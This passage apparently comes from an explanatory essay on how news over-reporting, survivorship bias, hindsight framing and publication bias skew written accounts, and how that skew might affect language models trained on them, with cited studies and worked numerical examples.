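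Acisu also counted only articles that used the search terms more than once. This reduced the already low counts for causes such as stroke and cancer, mostly because obituaries name a cause of death without discussing it. Common causes of death do appear in print, but often only in passing, so their measured frequency depends on whether passing mentions are counted.

In a rough comparison based on three of these counts, homicide got about 220 times as much coverage per death as heart disease in the Eugene newspaper, 110 times as much in Isch's archive, and 450 times as much in the *New York Times* in 2023. These figures would be reporting ratios for homicide if homicide and heart disease were the only causes of death. The Eugene count is of deaths and the others are of articles, so the differences between the figures may not mean much, but all three are above 100.

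Studies disagree on whether causes of death that kill more people get less press coverage. Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, found a negative correlation for 2003. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people that year but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. But Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, found a rank correlation of −0.02, which is practically zero. Tobacco got the least coverage in their main database although it caused nearly 16% of US deaths in 2017, but poor diet, which is neither rare nor dramatic, got the most. The result depends on which causes a researcher includes, and a list with many new and frightening hazards will tend to give a negative correlation.

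Our World in Data attributes this over-reporting to both surprise and reader interest. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about those deaths would be the same tomorrow as today. Reports of rare events include the victim's name, face and story, which makes readers more likely to click.

### Surprise within a single disease

Causes of death differ in many ways besides rarity, so a cleaner way to test how surprise affects news coverage is to follow one disease over time. In *Death and the Media*, Costa and Kahn (2015) did this for typhoid, which killed 10–20% of the people who caught it. They matched weekly typhoid deaths in six US cities between 1890 and 1938 with the number of articles mentioning the disease in a major newspaper from each city. They measured surprise by comparing each week's death rate with the average of the previous two years or, in another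 version, with a statistical forecast.

Coverage rose with the number of deaths, but responded more to an unexpected rise in deaths than to an unexpected fall. If only surprise mattered, good and bad surprises of the same size should have had the same effect. Costa and Kahn suggest that bad news was more useful, because readers who learned of an outbreak could boil their water. They also mention psychological theories that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

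Coverage also became more sensitive to deaths after cities cleaned up their water. In Philadelphia, weekly typhoid deaths averaged 1.09 per 100,000 people five years before filtration and chlorination, and 0.15 five years after. If each death also got more mentions on average once typhoid was rare, newspapers would understate how far the danger had fallen, and correcting accounts from different periods with the same reporting ratio would be a mistake.

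### Do readers follow coverage or death rates?

Lichtenstein and colleagues counted deaths reported in the newspaper to explain people's errors about risk. They told students the yearly US death toll from either motor vehicle accidents (50,000) or electrocution (1,000), then asked them to estimate the toll from 40 other causes. On logarithmic scales, the average estimates correlated with the true frequencies at 0.89 and 0.91 in the two groups. The correlations with newspaper coverage were only 0.56 and 0.54, so the estimates followed death rates much more closely than they followed coverage.

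The true figures ranged from about one death a year to more than 1.7 million, so anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will give estimates that correlate highly with them. The errors were still large. Students who started from the motor vehicle figure estimated 25,900 deaths from heart disease, when the true figure was 738,000, and 688 from tornadoes, when it was 90.

Much of this comes from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to that tendency and found that the remaining errors correlated with newspaper coverage at 0.59 and 0.56. Homicide is an example of how coverage might matter. When participants in another experiment judged which of two causes was more common and by how much, students thought homicide was about five times as common as suicide, and members of the League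 of Women Voters, a civic organisation, thought it was about seven times as common. Both answers fall between the true ratio of 0.77 and the ratio of 9.6 in the newspaper's coverage. But students who estimated yearly deaths put homicides only 13% to 26% above suicides, so the size of the error depended a good deal on which question was asked.

Other errors don't match the newspaper's coverage. The newspaper reported about twice as many deaths from heart disease as from cancer, but the students thought cancer killed about twice as many people as heart disease. They also overestimated deaths from pregnancy, childbirth and abortion by a factor of two to four, although the newspaper reported none. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that young people have more direct exposure to these deaths than to deaths from strokes.

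Personal experience may also explain how people can know more about risk than they would learn from their newspaper. People's ratings of how close they had been to someone who died of a given cause correlated with the true frequencies at 0.82, while newspaper coverage correlated with them at 0.33. A language model has no such experience, though its training text may include mortality statistics.

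None of these correlations proves that coverage causes errors. A tornado's drama could lead editors to report it and, separately, make it easy to remember. The newspaper count also began in January 1975, after the students made their paired comparisons in autumn 1974, so it is only a proxy for the coverage they had seen. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different coverage would be a better test.

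Surveys have a similar weakness. Our World in Data cites one from 2024 in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. But people who live in dangerous areas, or who already worry about crime, may follow such news more closely. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* describes a British study in which people underestimated deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated deaths from injuries and infections. Media coverage could explain this pattern, but so could the general tendency to overestimate rare causes.

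In one experiment, warning people about selective news coverage did little to correct these errors, which suggests that people don't make them only because they have never considered how selective the news is. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to 29 students how publicity and vividness distort estimates, then asked them to improve 19 answers that earlier participants had got badly wrong. On average, about 54% of the students' new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% in a group of 27 who got no explanation. The effect was perhaps small because a warning that newspapers over-report homicide gives the direction of the error but not its size.

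## Missing failures and explanations written after the outcome

Many failures leave no record at all, whereas deaths are registered even though a newspaper may print far less about a stroke than about a homicide. When a company folds, its website disappears, its staff find other jobs, and its founders may never write about it. Anyone who learns about companies from the records that remain will learn mostly about those that lasted. This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be observed.

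The people who wrote the remaining accounts also knew how things had turned out. That knowledge influenced which earlier events they mentioned and how they described them, so an outcome that surprised everyone at the time can look as if it had been coming for years.

### Failures that leave no record

The computer scientist Doug Lenat encountered survivorship bias while building Cyc, a system whose developers entered common-sense knowledge by hand. In a 1999 interview that Gordon and Van Durme quote, he recalled that Cyc had once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from earlier times in its database was famous. Most farm workers and servants of the time had left too little trace for anyone to enter them.

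Failures that somebody recorded but found dull are easier to correct for than failures nobody recorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people open restaurants and 400 of the restaurants are still open five years later. If each surviving restaurant gets an average of 50 mentions and each closed one gets a single mention, survivors account for 97% of the mentions. A researcher who knew that survivors get 50 times as many mentions could use the selection formula to recover the true survival rate of 40%. She could also search harder for the closed restaurants, since each may still appear in a one-line notice in a local paper.

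If closed restaurants get no mentions, survivors account for 100% of mentions. That would also be true if only four restaurants had survived, so no correction can recover the survival rate from the mentions. The researcher needs a list of every restaurant that opened, such as a register of licences. A restaurant can be missing from a language model's training text even if a city office has a complete file on it.

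### Surviving funds and all funds

Investment funds are a standard example, because a fund with poor returns is more likely to close and drop out of later lists. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe the problem as a mixture. The full market consists of entities that survived and entities that didn't, and a dataset that drops the second group describes a different market. For average returns, this gives

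survivors' average − average of all funds = share that closed × (survivors' average − closed funds' average)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 funds exist at the start of a year and 10 close before the end. The 90 survivors return 8% on average, while the other 10 lose 12% before they close. The average over all 100 is 6%. A list of survivors therefore overstates the return by 2 percentage points, which is 10% of the 20-point gap between the groups.

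The error can be much larger for risk than for the average return. If all 10 closed funds and 2 of the survivors lost more than 10% of their value, the true chance of such a loss was 12%, but among the survivors it was 2.2%. An investor who studied the survivors would overestimate her return by a third and underestimate her chance of a loss that large by a factor of more than five.

Finance researchers can avoid survivorship bias by including every fund or company that existed on the date in question, even if it later closed. Kong and colleagues recommend this, but few researchers who use language models in finance seem to discuss the problem. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025, and only about two (1.2%) mentioned it.

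Survivorship bias can also come from the test questions. Researchers often write forecasting questions from past news, which covers companies that fail or leave the market less than active ones. A model could then score well on a test that has no questions about bankruptcies, the kind of event that a risk manager most needs to foresee.

The evidence that models have absorbed the bias is indirect. Kong and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted, and in which models were more confident about larger companies. Training text full of big, long-lived companies could produce both results. But more information is available about large companies, which might justify some of the extra confidence.

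### Why the habits of survivors don't explain survival

Survivorship bias distorts explanations as well as rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new companies survive, and that 90 of those survivors took bold risks early on. The survivors' founders write memoirs, and nine out of ten recommend boldness. But 810 of the 900 failed companies took bold risks too. Boldness made no difference to the survival rate, which was 10% for both the bold companies (90 of 900) and the cautious ones (10 of 100).

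The memoirs fit all three rows of this table equally well because they contain no information about the failed companies. Readers therefore can't tell from the memoirs whether boldness helped or harmed.

| Share of failed companies that took bold risks | Survival rate of bold companies | Survival rate of cautious companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.2% | 52.6% |

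Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, identifies the missing number:

P(survival | bold) ÷ P(survival) = P(bold | survival) ÷ P(bold)

The left side is how much more likely a bold company is to survive than a company in general. The memoirs supply only the first term on the right, 90%. A reader also needs to know how common boldness was among all companies, including those that left no memoir. Even then, a difference in survival rates could be due to confounding, for instance if founders with rich parents were both bolder and better able to survive a bad year.

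A language model that learned from these memoirs could correctly answer that most successful companies took bold risks. The danger comes when a founder asks whether she should take one. Her question is about P(survival | bold), and a fluent answer based on P(bold | survival) might sound just as relevant. (Whether models in fact expect success too often is a separate empirical question.)

### Explanations written with the ending known

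Hindsight framing means describing what led up to an event in light of how it ended, which makes the ending look more likely than it was. Unlike survivorship bias, which affects which cases get written about, hindsight framing affects how authors describe them, so it can occur even if every case is written about.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for passages in news that could bias a reader, lists typical signs of hindsight bias, including phrases such as "it was inevitable", blame that depends on knowing the result, and early warnings quoted without saying how uncertain people were. An article has this fault if it presents a policy's failure as obvious from the beginning, but not if it describes how analysts disagreed at the launch and then adds that the critics turned out to be right. Both articles might report the same failure and be accurate about what the critics had predicted.

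The two distortions can reinforce each other. A journalist may call a founder visionary if a risky expansion succeeds and reckless if it fails. In text written this way, founders described as reckless almost always fail, because the failure led the journalist to choose that word. A reader would learn little about which expansions will fail, since nobody knows beforehand which word will apply.

Psychologists have studied the corresponding error in individual judgement since the 1970s. People who know an outcome tend to give it a higher probability than people who don't, an effect Baruch Fischhoff tested in experiments published in 1975. According to *I knew it all along*, he concluded that people immediately absorb the outcome into what they already know and can then no longer retrieve the judgement they would have made without it.

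A later experiment supports the effect but not the idea that it is irreversible. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome at 60.66% on average when they judged in hindsight and 49.54% when they judged in foresight. Among those who gave a hindsight judgement first and a foresight judgement second, the average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, close to what people who didn't know the outcome would have given. People can apparently set aside an outcome they already know, at least when an experimenter asks them to, but journalists and memoirists are seldom asked to do this.

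The bias also has several components, which don't always change in the same direction. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared ratings from before and after an outcome. Participants remembered their own expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. But their ratings of how foreseeable the outcome was fell by 12.6 points, and of how inevitable it was by 8.5. Hindsight framing in text mostly concerns foreseeability and inevitability, so evidence that people misremember their own forecasts doesn't by itself show that they will write about events as inevitable.

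In accident investigation, though, hindsight bias seems to affect the written reports. *Complexity in simulation-based education* mentions a review that identified more than 800 articles on the bias. It also says that safety experts have often blamed hindsight bias for reports that neglect an accident's complexity and so teach less than they could about preventing the next one.

### Wikipedia before and after an event

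Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, so researchers can compare versions of an article from before and after an event. This comparison is a good test of hindsight framing because the subject stays the same and only the writers' knowledge of the outcome changes. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias occurs in written work such as Wikipedia as well as in individual judgement.

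Across a broad variety of events, however, most articles showed no trace of this bias. The evidence for it was robust in articles on disasters, but articles on events such as elections showed no such shift. Wikipedia's rule that authors must rely on verifiable sources may have kept some of the bias out, but that wouldn't explain why the rule was less effective for disasters.

Meuer and colleagues examined three possible influences: how strongly an event makes people want to understand it, how much verifiable information exists about its causes, and which content policies authors must follow. The first two could plausibly explain why disasters are different. People want to know how a disaster could have happened, and an official inquiry may then give authors many causes to cite. An article can follow every rule on sources and still give more space to the warnings that came true.

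In one experiment, German and Vietnamese participants read the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Some read the version from before the 2011 disaster, and others read the version from eight weeks after it, which explained what had gone wrong. The explanations made the disaster seem more inevitable and more foreseeable. In other experiments, biased articles produced hindsight bias in people who had never heard of the event and increased it in people who already had it.

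This suggests that hindsight framing is probably uneven across a language model's training text. If it is most common in accounts of disasters, which newspapers also over-report, then the training text about those events would contain both distortions.

### Why described warning signs may mislead a model

People who ask a model about a plan usually describe the circumstances, including anything that worries them. A model that learned from accounts written in hindsight may then overestimate the probability of a bad outcome given those warning signs.

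The database moves can illustrate this with new, invented numbers. Of 10,000 moves, 200 cause an outage. An engineer objected beforehand in 160 of those 200 cases and in 2,940 of the 9,800 that went well. To leave out the effect of missing cases, suppose that every company publishes an account. Authors always mention any objection after an outage. After a smooth move, they mention only one objection in 30, because it no longer seems important.

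| | Followed by an outage | Not followed by an outage | Share with an outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to which an engineer objected | 160 | 2,940 | 5.2% |
| Accounts that mention an objection | 160 | 98 | 62% |

The objection is a real warning sign, since it raises the chance of an outage from 2% to 5.2%. But a reader of the accounts would put that chance at 62%, even though every account is true and no company is missing. The calculation has the same form as the selection formula:

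odds of the outcome, given a described sign = odds of the outcome, given a real sign × m₁ ÷ m₀

Here m₁ is the chance that an author mentions the sign when the outcome followed, and m₀ is the same chance when it didn't. In the example, m₁ ÷ m₀ is 30. If companies with an outage were also 16 times as likely as those without one to publish an account, the two factors would multiply, and the figure would rise to 96%.

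When a manager tells a chatbot that one of her engineers has objected to a planned move, she does so because she wants advice. Her description resembles accounts in the training text, but those were written because an outage followed. If the chatbot treats the two alike, it will exaggerate the risk. A model could learn how often outages follow such objections from minutes and change requests written before the move, but companies have little reason to publish them.

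This argument depends on how models use such accounts, which nobody seems to have tested directly. Research on medical diagnosis offers some related evidence. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) ranked facts about patients in hindsight and added one of them to the evidence a model had seen so far. The model gave the correct diagnosis in 48.5% of 33 cases when the top-ranked fact was added after the first step, compared with 3.0% when a control fact was added. Some of this gap was to be expected, because the control facts weren't matched for how much information they contained. Still, the result shows how much easier a case becomes once someone has picked out the fact that mattered. A doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis has to find that fact among many others.

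Medical records raise a similar concern, because a doctor may write or revise a patient's history after the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) looked for signs of this in the cases that researchers use to test models. Among cases with an explicit admission examination, the correct diagnosis ranked first 20.2 percentage points more often with the patient's history than with only the complaint that brought the patient in. Deleting disease names wouldn't remove such clues, since the most informative words were mostly descriptions of symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations.

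But a patient's history should be more informative than a single complaint, even before anyone knows the diagnosis. The audit therefore treats its comparison of different versions of the case text only as an upper limit on hindsight. A more precise estimate would require notes that doctors finished before the diagnosis, much like the early versions of Wikipedia articles.

### Simply knowing what happened

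A model can also get a past event right because it remembers the result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020. The question included no financial information, so there were no warning signs for the model to overrate. The model assigned a probability of about 0.97 to "up".

Memory of Amazon's spending inflates the model's score on a test about 2020 but doesn't directly affect its forecast for a new company. An exaggerated link between warning signs and failure would carry over to new cases, which matters to someone using the model for planning. A test on past events can't easily separate the two, since both push the model toward what really happened.

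Researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. This doesn't seem to work well. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) cites a result in which models instructed this way still showed a 52% performance gap compared with true ignorance. Another option is to use a model too old to know the result. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose original training text excluded links created after 2017, as a check on newer models that rated biotech news. The older model can't know how a clinical trial ended in 2021, but it is also less capable, so a difference between the models isn't necessarily due to hindsight. It could also have learned hindsight framing from accounts of earlier events.

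Jia's own experiments suggest that memory is often less specific than a stored result. HindsightBench gives a model economic data for a particular month and prompts it to propose hypotheses about the market, each with a direction. One version of the prompt omits the date, and another includes it. Jia measures how much more often the model is pessimistic in crisis months, such as late 2008, than in calm years. Adding the date significantly widened that gap in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which he could measure it.

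He also put false dates on real data. In a variant that shifted the dates by exactly six years, the gap in pessimism was 16.6 percentage points larger when he sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one. The model had apparently applied the usual account of a period to figures from another time. A model that has read many retrospective accounts of 2008 may associate the date itself with disaster, which is different from exaggerating warning signs in hindsight or recalling a particular result.

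### Direct tests in language models

Few studies have tested language models directly for survivorship bias or hindsight bias, and most of the evidence on survivorship bias comes from old models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Each test described a management decision in two versions that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. A score of 0 meant no average difference in the expected direction, and 1 was the maximum.

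The models averaged 0.41 for survivorship bias, which tied for the second-highest score of all 30 biases. Their scores ranged from about zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. For hindsight bias, the models averaged 0.33, and every model scored between 0.12 and 0.53.

Larger models often showed more survivorship bias. The score rose from 0.39 to 0.73 to 0.82 across the three sizes of Llama 3.1, and it roughly doubled from the smaller to the larger Gemma 2 model. Mistral's models were a mild exception, with the small one scoring 0.72 and the large one 0.64. *MindScope* (2024) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also showed more survivorship bias than the 7-billion-parameter version, although it showed less of most other biases. The reason isn't clear, but perhaps larger models made more use of the success stories in the question while smaller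 ones ignored them.

The most detailed recent test of hindsight bias in language models found a small effect in the opposite direction from the usual human bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, the model estimated an outcome's probability in advance. In another, Jhang told the model that the outcome had occurred, then asked it to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. A model with the human bias would give a higher probability after being told the outcome.

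Four recent configurations gave slightly lower numbers instead: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. Gemini's numbers fell by an average of about 2 percentage points at the low setting and 4 at the high one. Jhang had planned to test only for a rise, so the drop is a descriptive result. He doesn't identify its cause.

The models may have overcorrected when told to set the outcome aside. When Jhang left out that instruction but asked the same retrospective question, the estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude and 0.9 points for Gemini at the high setting. The situations are also publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training. Jhang mentions another 2026 study, by Matsuura and colleagues, that compared clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with ordinary hindsight bias, so the direction of the shift may depend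 on the task.

These results don't show that newer models have overcome hindsight bias, because Malberg and Jhang used different questions and scales. Both also put the outcome or the success stories into the prompt, so they measured how that information changed a model's answers, not whether retrospective accounts in the training text had already distorted its estimates. A model could completely ignore an outcome when told to and still give a distorted estimate, such as a 62% chance of an outage after an engineer objects.

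### When failures get more attention than successes

Unreported failures make success look too common in text. Complaint forums and post-mortems (engineers' reports on what went wrong) instead make failure look too common, because people write them, like the incident reports on upgrades, when something has gone wrong. Gordon and Van Durme likewise note that text mentions planes crashing much more often than planes landing.

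Which tendency is stronger probably depends on what happens to the people who could write about the failure. After a server outage, the engineers still have their jobs, and their employer may require a report. After a company collapses, the people who know most about it have moved on to other work and may be embarrassed or afraid of a lawsuit. Text may therefore overstate the failure rate of servers and understate that of companies, even if the writers are equally honest.

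Both distortions can also affect the same set of failures. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 new products fail. Of these, 630 are never mentioned, while the other 70 become notorious and get 20 mentions each. The 300 successes get one mention each. Failures then make up 82% of mentions (1,400 of 1,700) but only 70% of products, even though nine in ten failed products are missing from the text.

A model trained on these mentions would overestimate the failure rate somewhat, but it could be much more wrong about why products fail. If the notorious failed products caught fire or led to lawsuits, while most of the others simply found too few buyers, the model's advice to a manager might include long warnings about fires and little about weak demand. Removing mentions of failure until they made up 70% of the total would correct the rate but would not change that advice.

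## Publication bias in the scientific literature

Statistics from scientific papers could correct the skew in ordinary accounts, because researchers count the failures in an experiment as well as the successes. But publication bias can keep entire experiments out of the literature, because researchers and journals are more likely to write up and publish significant or positive results than other results. A result is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Researchers call a result that misses this threshold a null result.

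An experiment passes through several filters before a person or a language model reads about it. Someone has to write it up, a journal has to accept the paper, the authors have to report the planned analysis in full and mention its result in the abstract, and other researchers have to cite it. Each filter has its own reporting ratio for positive results, and the overall ratio is their product, so several mild preferences can combine into a strong one.

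### Writing up and acceptance

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 experiments that TESS, a US programme, funded between 2002 and 2012. Each experiment varied part of a survey, such as the wording of a question, for a representative sample of Americans. TESS archives all its studies, including those that never reached a journal. Reviewers had approved every proposal and TESS required adequate samples, so low quality alone doesn't explain why some studies went unpublished.

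| | Null results | Mixed results | Strong results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Strong results, which supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, were about three times as likely as null results to appear in a journal. Nearly all of that difference arose before submission. Researchers wrote up 96% of strong results but only 35% of null results, a ratio of 2.7. Of the results written up, journals published 64% of the strong ones and 59% of the null ones, a ratio of 1.1. The second difference wasn't statistically significant, but 17 written-up null results are too few to rule out a moderate preference among editors. Those 17 may also have been the most publishable of the 48 null results. A later analysis of TESS applicants by Moniz,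 Druckman and Freese also found that statistical significance strongly influenced whether researchers wrote up and submitted a paper, but not whether a journal then published it.

Journals may still be partly responsible, because researchers try to guess what editors want. Franco and colleagues received detailed replies from 26 researchers who hadn't written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they thought null results had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had given the work a lower priority and turned to other projects. The remaining two left their null results unpublished but eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, based on weaker studies with smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

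Franco and colleagues classified each result by how the researchers described it, without reanalysing the data. In their presentation of the study, they explain that the experiments often allowed many comparisons, so an outsider could not tell which one the researchers had originally cared about. A researcher who interpreted weak data favourably would therefore count as having a strong or mixed result, so the true share of null results may have been above 22%.

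*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) examined later TESS projects and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

### Drug trials and their published versions

Medicine has an unusually complete record of what researchers tried. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles.

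According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles conveyed a positive outcome. Leaving out trials would alone have raised the share of positive results from 51% to 73%, and the favourable write-ups raised it to 94%. The selection formula describes only the first increase, because it assumes that whoever writes about an outcome reports it correctly.

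Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the study by repeating the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were reported as negative, two were reported with significant results, and six were not published. They calculated that the share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA had risen from 11% for the older drugs to 47%.

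Publication bias also had less effect on doctors' estimates of how well the newer drugs worked. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as a standardised effect, which is the difference between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). For the newer drugs, the average standardised effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in journals. This gap of 0.05 was half the gap for the older drugs.

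But the drugs varied widely around that average. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone. The journals contained two trials of it, both positive, while the FDA had seven, five of them negative. Someone relying on the journals could estimate the benefit of most new antidepressants fairly well but be badly wrong about vilazodone.

Publishing every trial wouldn't completely solve the problem either. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* calculated each older drug's effect from FDA data and from journal articles. All the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) and of a controlled-release form of paroxetine had been published, yet the drugs' effects were still 10% and 11% smaller in the FDA data than in the journals. For nefazodone, the effect was 41% smaller.

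Publication bias also occurs outside the drug industry. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* traced trials of therapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 55 grants that led to trials, 13 produced no publication. Adding investigators' data from unpublished trials lowered the standardised effect from 0.52 to 0.39. The unpublished data covered only six comparisons with a control group, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

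### Abstracts and citations

An abstract is often the only part of a paper that people read, and it may leave out null results that the paper reports. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to extract information from 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. They first checked the model against a sample in which experts had settled every disagreement, and it outperformed trained graduate assistants. Among the abstracts of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% reported a significant result, 18% reported a null result, and 1.7% reported only null results.

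To judge how odd that is, Briggs and colleagues estimated how many null results there should be. They assumed that three-quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are correct, and that a test has a 25% chance of detecting a real effect, which is an estimate for the whole discipline. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the share of tests that find nothing is

1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80

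If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If every study with a significant result is published with one in its abstract, the observed 1.7% implies that a study with only null results has about a 4% chance of being published with one of them in its abstract, a reporting ratio of about 26. Under other plausible assumptions, Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are favored by a factor of between 10 and 100.

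This is far above the ratio of three in the TESS experiments, but the two figures measure different things. The larger one also reflects researchers trying further analyses until one was significant, or leaving a null result out of the abstract. It depends on assumptions about how many null results existed, whereas Franco and colleagues could count them. Places in TESS were also hard to win, and its experiments had adequate samples, which may have given researchers more reason to publish whatever they found.

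Political science as a whole shows no sign of the improvement seen in TESS. The share of abstracts with only null results was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024. It was 6.3% among studies with plans registered in advance, but researchers who register their plans may differ in other ways. Briggs and colleagues also cite a comparison from psychology, in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept on the strength of the plan, before anyone knows the results.

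Citations are the last filter, and they matter for language models because every citation can repeat a finding in new text. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, studied this filter together with the earlier ones for treatments of depression. The TESS experiments can illustrate how the filters combine. With mixed results excluded, strong results made up 65% of the experiments and 85% of those published. If each published strong result were cited twice as often as each published null result (a hypothetical figure), strong results would receive 92% of the citations.

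### How selection inflates effects

Selecting results for statistical significance changes the size of published effects as well as their number. Suppose a treatment has a true standardised effect of 0.2, which means that a randomly chosen treated person has a 56% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen untreated one. Many teams test it, each with 50 people per group. Their estimates vary by chance around 0.2, with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of 0.2.

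To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39 in this case. If journals publish only significant positive results, a team can publish only if chance raises its estimate to at least roughly twice the true effect. This happens to about 17% of teams, and their estimates average 0.50. A reader of all the published studies would conclude that a treated person has a 64% chance of doing better, though no team made an error or reported anything false.

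For a true effect d and standard error s, the published average is

d + s × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − d/s

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c, so 1 − Φ(c) is the share of studies that get published.

| True effect | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 |
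| 0.5 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.81 |

The average published effect is nearly the same for a useless treatment as for one with a small benefit. More teams fail to find a significant effect when the treatment is useless, but those teams don't publish their results. Publication bias distorts estimates of large effects much less, because nearly every study of them finds a significant result.

In practice, some null results are published. If all other results were a third as likely to be published as significant positive ones, roughly as in TESS, the average published effect would be 0.28 instead of 0.50. Larger studies also reduce the error. With 200 people per group, half of the studies would be significant, and the average would be 0.28 even under the strict filter. So if journals select for significance, small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, and statisticians use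 this pattern to look for missing studies.

### Corrected estimates in four fields

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, applied such methods to more than 68,000 meta-analyses, studies that combine earlier results on the same question. They averaged over many models of publication selection because nobody knows exactly how it worked in any given literature.

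Some of the models assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. They estimate how much less likely a study was to be published if its result was not statistically significant or pointed in the unwanted direction. Others fit a trend relating effects to standard errors, then extend it to a hypothetical study so large that its standard error is zero. Still others assume that a study's results don't affect whether it is published.

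Before seeing the data, the method gives equal probability to the presence and absence of an effect, of selection, and of variation in the true effect between studies. Each model then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. For instance, suppose two models start with equal weight, one without selection that estimates an effect of 0.40 and one with selection that estimates 0.20. If the observed results are three times as probable under the second model, it gets three-quarters of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.25.

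| Field | Median effect before correction | Median effect after correction | Median probability of an effect, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.24 | 0.13 | 38.0% → 29.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 0.62 | 0.43 | 99.8% → 70.7% |
| Psychology | 0.37 | 0.26 | 98.9% → 55.7% |
| Economics | 0.20 | 0.07 | 99.9% → 29.7% |

The corrected effects are calculated on the assumption that an effect exists, so including the models with no effect would lower them further. The probabilities that an effect exists start from an assumed 50%, and the data in the median psychology meta-analysis change that only slightly. The figure for economics means that the typical meta-analysis gives some evidence against an average effect once the method allows for selection, not that 70% of economic findings are false.

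Medicine had the least evidence of selection, even though its median effect fell by almost half. The median medical meta-analysis contains only five estimates, often too few to show whether selection took place. Medical meta-analyses also cover outcomes such as side effects, for which researchers may have little reason to want a significant result.

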